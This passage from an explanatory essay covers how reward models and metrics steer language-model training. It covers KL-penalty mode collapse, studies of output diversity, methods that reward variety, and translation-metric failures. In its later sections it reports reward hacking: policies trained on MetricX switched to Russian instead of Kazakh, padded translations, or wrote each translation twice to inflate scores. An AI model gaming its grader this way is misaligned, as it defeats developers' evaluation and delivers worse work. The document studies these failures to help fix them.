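A better rule is to count an explanation only if something other than the thesis supports it. The tradition that ghosts appear to certain people existed long before anyone used it to defend James's governess. Nothing suggests that Mrs. Grose is lying about Quint's death. Under this rule, the essay still explains only one of the four passages, and its three new claims raise the number of inferences from five to eight without adding a sound one. The reward is 1 × 1/4 × 2/8, or about 0.06, so inventing the plot lowered the score.

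Applying the rule still requires judgement. Critics from different schools may disagree about whether the conventions of ghost stories count as support. A language model applying the rule may classify a confident but unsupported explanation as supported.

Before training, a developer can test whether the reward model favors style over sound interpretation. The developer commissions essays, as polished as possible, for several readings that experts reject, such as that Peter Quint is alive in *The Turn of the Screw*, and clumsy but sound essays for readings they accept. The polished essays should score lower. Swapping the speakers of a few quotations in a good essay should also lower its score.

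## What happens when training pushes hard on the grader

A grader can pass tests like these before training and still fail once training starts. In a test, it scores outputs that weren't produced to get a high score from it, and many of its mistakes cancel out. Training favours the highest-scoring outputs, which include those the grader overrates. As the policy improves, the grader also has to choose among outputs that are all fairly good, which is harder than telling good ones from bad.

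Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested this harder choice. For each of about 200 passages, they drew eight machine translations at random and checked whether a grader picked the one that annotators had scored highest. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. From English into Chinese, six reference-free metrics were right 14% to 18% of the time, and the best language model, which compared the translations in pairs, was right 22% of the time. Into Russian, the best language model was right 37% of the time, while the metrics still did little better than guessing. In a related result, Kanojia and colleagues found that three metrics agreed closely on 80,000 candidate translations, but mainly because all three could tell usable translations from broken ones.

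### The objective and its optimum

Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. The standard objective is to maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(current probability / starting probability) over the policy's outputs. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the starting model rarely wrote. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing reward without such a penalty inevitably collapses the model's distribution.

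The penalty doesn't prevent collapse, though. The policy that maximizes the objective gives each output

final probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to compare two outputs, A and B. Z cancels out, which leaves

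P(A) / P(B) = (starting ratio of A to B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the two correct Friday translations start out equally likely, and their scores differ by 0.41, the gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns from a 60 to 40 split among judges. With β at 0.1, the favoured version becomes exp(4.1), or about 60, times as likely as the other. If these are the only two outputs, its share is about 98%.

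| β | Odds for the favoured version | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,600 to 1 | 99.97% |

With β at 1, the policy reproduces the judges' split. At 0.1, a mild majority preference almost eliminates a correct translation. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring output about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

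These figures describe the end point of perfect training, which real runs don't reach. GRPO also rescales the rewards in each group, so the same β can have different effects in different set-ups. But the direction of the change is clear, and more data or computing power would only bring the policy closer to this end point.

A larger β preserves the starting model's variety, but it also preserves its flaws. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the better of two outputs has a reward of 1.0 but a starting probability of only 0.26%, while the other has a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of 1.7%. The final policy gives the better output the higher probability only if β is below about 0.13.

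### Equal scores keep the mix but don't repair it

If two outputs have the same score, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, whatever the value of β. A grader that gives every faultless translation the same score, as error marking is meant to do, therefore preserves the variety a policy already has among those translations.

Training with a perfect grader doesn't bring back variety that the policy has already lost. Suppose an earlier round of training left the policy writing "The meeting was put off until Friday" 19 times as often as "They postponed the meeting to Friday". A perfect grader would give both full marks, so the ratio would still be 19 to 1 after training. If the probability of the second version had fallen to zero, it would stay at zero.

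### How alike models' outputs are

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured variety by sampling ten answers from each of 20 models to prompts such as "Tell me a riddle". They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names is a repeat. A trained classifier made these decisions and matched human labels 79% of the time. A second measure, utility, also accounts for quality. Each new answer scores its quality rating, from 1 to 10, repeats score zero, and later answers count for less. A perfect answer repeated ten times would get about 2.2.

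| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.7 | 2.8 |

The smallest models gave the most varied answers, but the low utility of the smallest Llama suggests that many of its answers were poor. Eight members of the research team also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. All had received some form of training to be helpful, so the results don't measure how much variety that training removed.

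Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar answers are within and across models. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models and compared embeddings of the answers, where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller cluster of answers called it a weaver.

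Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated part of this study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), using 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were both more common than the weaver (13.6%), and there were many rarer images, such as a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Across all the topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, so the newer models don't seem clearly more varied on this measure, although the requests were different.

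Schaeffer and colleagues' main criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity figures only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the original answers and found that even pairs expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so the repetition is real but smaller than it first appeared.

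There is also no good human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting answers from crowd workers but suspected that AI had written most of them. Collapse also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the data they should match.

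### Why equally good outputs get different scores

The 98% calculation needs only a small score gap between two good outputs, and reward models produce such gaps easily. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people judge each of 500 pairs. Reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less well on answers of similar quality, and on answers that people disagreed about. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since any measure of agreement falls when quality hardly varies. But training still pushes the policy toward the higher-scored output, whether or not the gap reflects a real difference in quality.

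Some of the gaps may come from a preference for familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness. People tended to rate the answer that a base model (one without training to be helpful) found more probable as the more helpful of the two. Zhang and colleagues describe such a reward as

reward = quality + α × ln(starting probability)

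where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Inserting this into the formula for the optimum gives

final probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α and β are both 0.1, γ is 2, so the policy squares the starting ratio between equally good outputs. The 19 to 1 ratio between the Friday translations becomes 361 to 1, and the rarer version's share drops from 5% to 0.3%. The estimates of α from the human ratings were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero, but they can't be used directly in this example because they were based on average probabilities per token.

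Equally correct answers can differ in quality. A familiar phrasing may be clearer, and people are entitled to prefer it. The bias toward familiar phrasing is easier to call a fault in fiction, where a reader may want something unexpected.

### Asking for variety

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which gives their paper its name, needs no training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings also rose.

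The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. When both requests were in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), coverage was 76% and 78%, respectively. So the position of the request mattered more than the probabilities.

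Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording their requests, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the study didn't measure quality. Rewording a prompt can apparently bring out less common outputs that a model can still produce, but it doesn't change the policy's default.

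### Rewarding difference during training

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes the training examples. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as deliberately keeping answers that are rare but good. The method measures how different an answer is by how rare it is. Because it selects rare answers from those with good scores, quality should suffer only if the grader overrates some of them.

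DARLING, another method from 2025, rewards outputs for being both good and different from one another, using a trained classifier to decide which ones differ in meaning. A simple version of this reward would multiply an output's quality by the share of the other outputs that differ from it. Suppose a policy writes three comedies about a returned ladder and one sad story about a coat, each with a quality score of 1. The coat story gets a reward of 1 and each comedy gets 1/3, so training would make the coat story more common.

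The same reward works badly for translation. The two correct Friday versions mean the same thing, so neither gets credit for differing from the other, while the incorrect Monday version gets credit for differing from both. If the grader correctly gives the Monday version a quality of 0, its reward is still 0. But if the grader mistakenly gives it 0.6, its reward is 0.6, while each correct version gets only 0.5. Without the factor for difference, each correct version would have received 1 and the Monday version 0.6.

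GX-Chen and colleagues derive a bonus directly from the formula for the optimum. They treat every output above a chosen score as equally good and pick the most probable of these as an anchor. The others get the anchor's reward plus

β × ln(anchor's starting probability / output's starting probability)

With β at 0.1, an output that starts 19 times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.29, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. This method can therefore restore lost variety, while equal scores only preserve the variety that is already there. GX-Chen and colleagues report that it improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that propose chemical compounds. However, the method depends heavily on the threshold, because a wrong output that gets past the grader and starts 10,000 times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.92.

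*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximizing average reward, which the divergence penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the output's current probability, so that at the optimum an output's probability is proportional to its reward. Two translations with equal rewards would then be equally common, but one with half the reward would still appear half as often as either, so the method may suit brainstorming better than court translation.

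### Picking the best-scored translation

Choosing outputs by their scores can expose a grader's faults even without training. Kanojia and colleagues collected up to 26 candidate translations of each document to create the machine-made references for WMT's 2026 evaluation. At first, a program kept the candidate with the best average rank on two reference-free metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi.

A language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian mistaken for Malay, which leaves 145. The problem was worst in languages with a neighbour that is much more common in training data. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Error marks from the metric xCOMET did not reveal the problem, since the selection with the fewest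 marked errors still had 131 documents in the wrong language.

Kanojia and colleagues tried several repairs. Taking the three top-ranked candidates and keeping the one most like the other two left 87 wrong-language documents, since several candidates can be in the same wrong language. Having GPT-5.5 correct the chosen documents left only one genuine case, but it rewrote over 98% of the documents to fix fewer than 5%. The best repair lowered a candidate's score by up to three standard deviations, depending on the language identifier's confidence that the language was wrong, and brought the count to zero. Without the penalty, there were 162 wrong-language documents, and the average MetricX score was only 0.05 points better on its 25-point scale. The zero slightly overstates the penalty's success, because the same identifier supplied both the penalty and the count. The penalty also lowered the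 scores of some correct Indonesian translations.

Later human scores showed that getting the language right wasn't enough. The references scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems in the evaluation when the program had chosen a translation by a leading general-purpose model. They scored 14 to 17 points lower when it had chosen one by an open model specialized in translation, and 24 points lower when that model had translated transcripts of speech. The program relied mainly on MetricX for its final selection and most often chose TranslateGemma, which Google had trained with MetricX as one of its graders. Kanojia and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the low scores, but a metric is likely to overrate a model trained to score well on it.

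### Training on a translation metric

Training can make a rare fault the normal output, whereas selection can only pick from outputs that already exist. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter model, on different versions of their reward. The table shows how often each trained model used the wrong language and how long its translations were. The last two columns give scores for translations from the main test languages. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, and this version of xCOMET gives translations in the wrong language the lowest possible score.

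| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word matching | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

Training on MetricX alone multiplied the odds of a wrong-language output by about 147, or roughly exp(5). Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, and at that value the formula for the optimum gives this increase if wrong-language outputs score only 0.05 points better on MetricX's 25-point scale. GRPO's rescaling makes this only a rough guide, but it shows that a very small fault in the grader can greatly change the model's outputs.

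The third row shows a second fault, which appeared after the first was repaired. The model now used the right language but padded its translations, which averaged 79 tokens compared with 62 for the references. xCOMET still rose, while spBLEU fell below its value before training. Rewarding translations whose words match those of the source brought the average back to 65 tokens. Liu and colleagues chose the weight of this reward by looking at spBLEU, which wasn't in the reward, and accepted somewhat worse scores on the trained metrics. Any developer can take this precaution, because it is harder for the policy to inflate a measure outside the reward.

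A much smaller model, trained with MetricX as the grader, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX works with or without a reference and receives all the texts as one input, so it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first one matched perfectly.

The full reward did improve translation. When human judges compared LLaMAX before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani into Portuguese and rated the two equal in 34%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

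### Narrow keys and imperfect graders

A developer can find out what went wrong in a training run by having judges look at the outputs that changed. If the judges accept outputs that the policy has stopped writing, the grader's standard was too narrow. For example, a reward for matching one reference can train the policy to stop writing "They postponed the meeting to Friday", even though that sentence is also correct. More references, or a grader that compares meanings, would help.

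If the judges reject outputs that now earn high scores, adding more accepted answers to the key won't help. Models exploited graders that had no answer key by writing Russian instead of Kazakh, padding their outputs and doubling translations. A reference can catch some of these faults, and in WMT's 2025 results it helped mainly with systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics. But every grader overrates something. A rubric that underweights voice, as in Spangher and colleagues' stories, will reward a policy for sacrificing voice to gain points elsewhere.

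A policy can lose diversity because the answer key is too narrow, or because a reward model without a key scores one good story 0.41 above another. Treating small gaps as ties would help in both cases. If the policy had already lost its variety before training, only a reward for varied outputs or new training examples could restore it, even with a perfect grader.

Fixing one kind of failure can cause the other. Liu and colleagues' word matching prevents padding, but it can also penalize a free translation whose words have no direct counterparts in the source. A bonus for rare outputs makes the policy's writing more varied, but when the grader misses errors, the rarest ones get the largest bonuses. Developers should therefore look for wrongly accepted outputs before they start rewarding variety.
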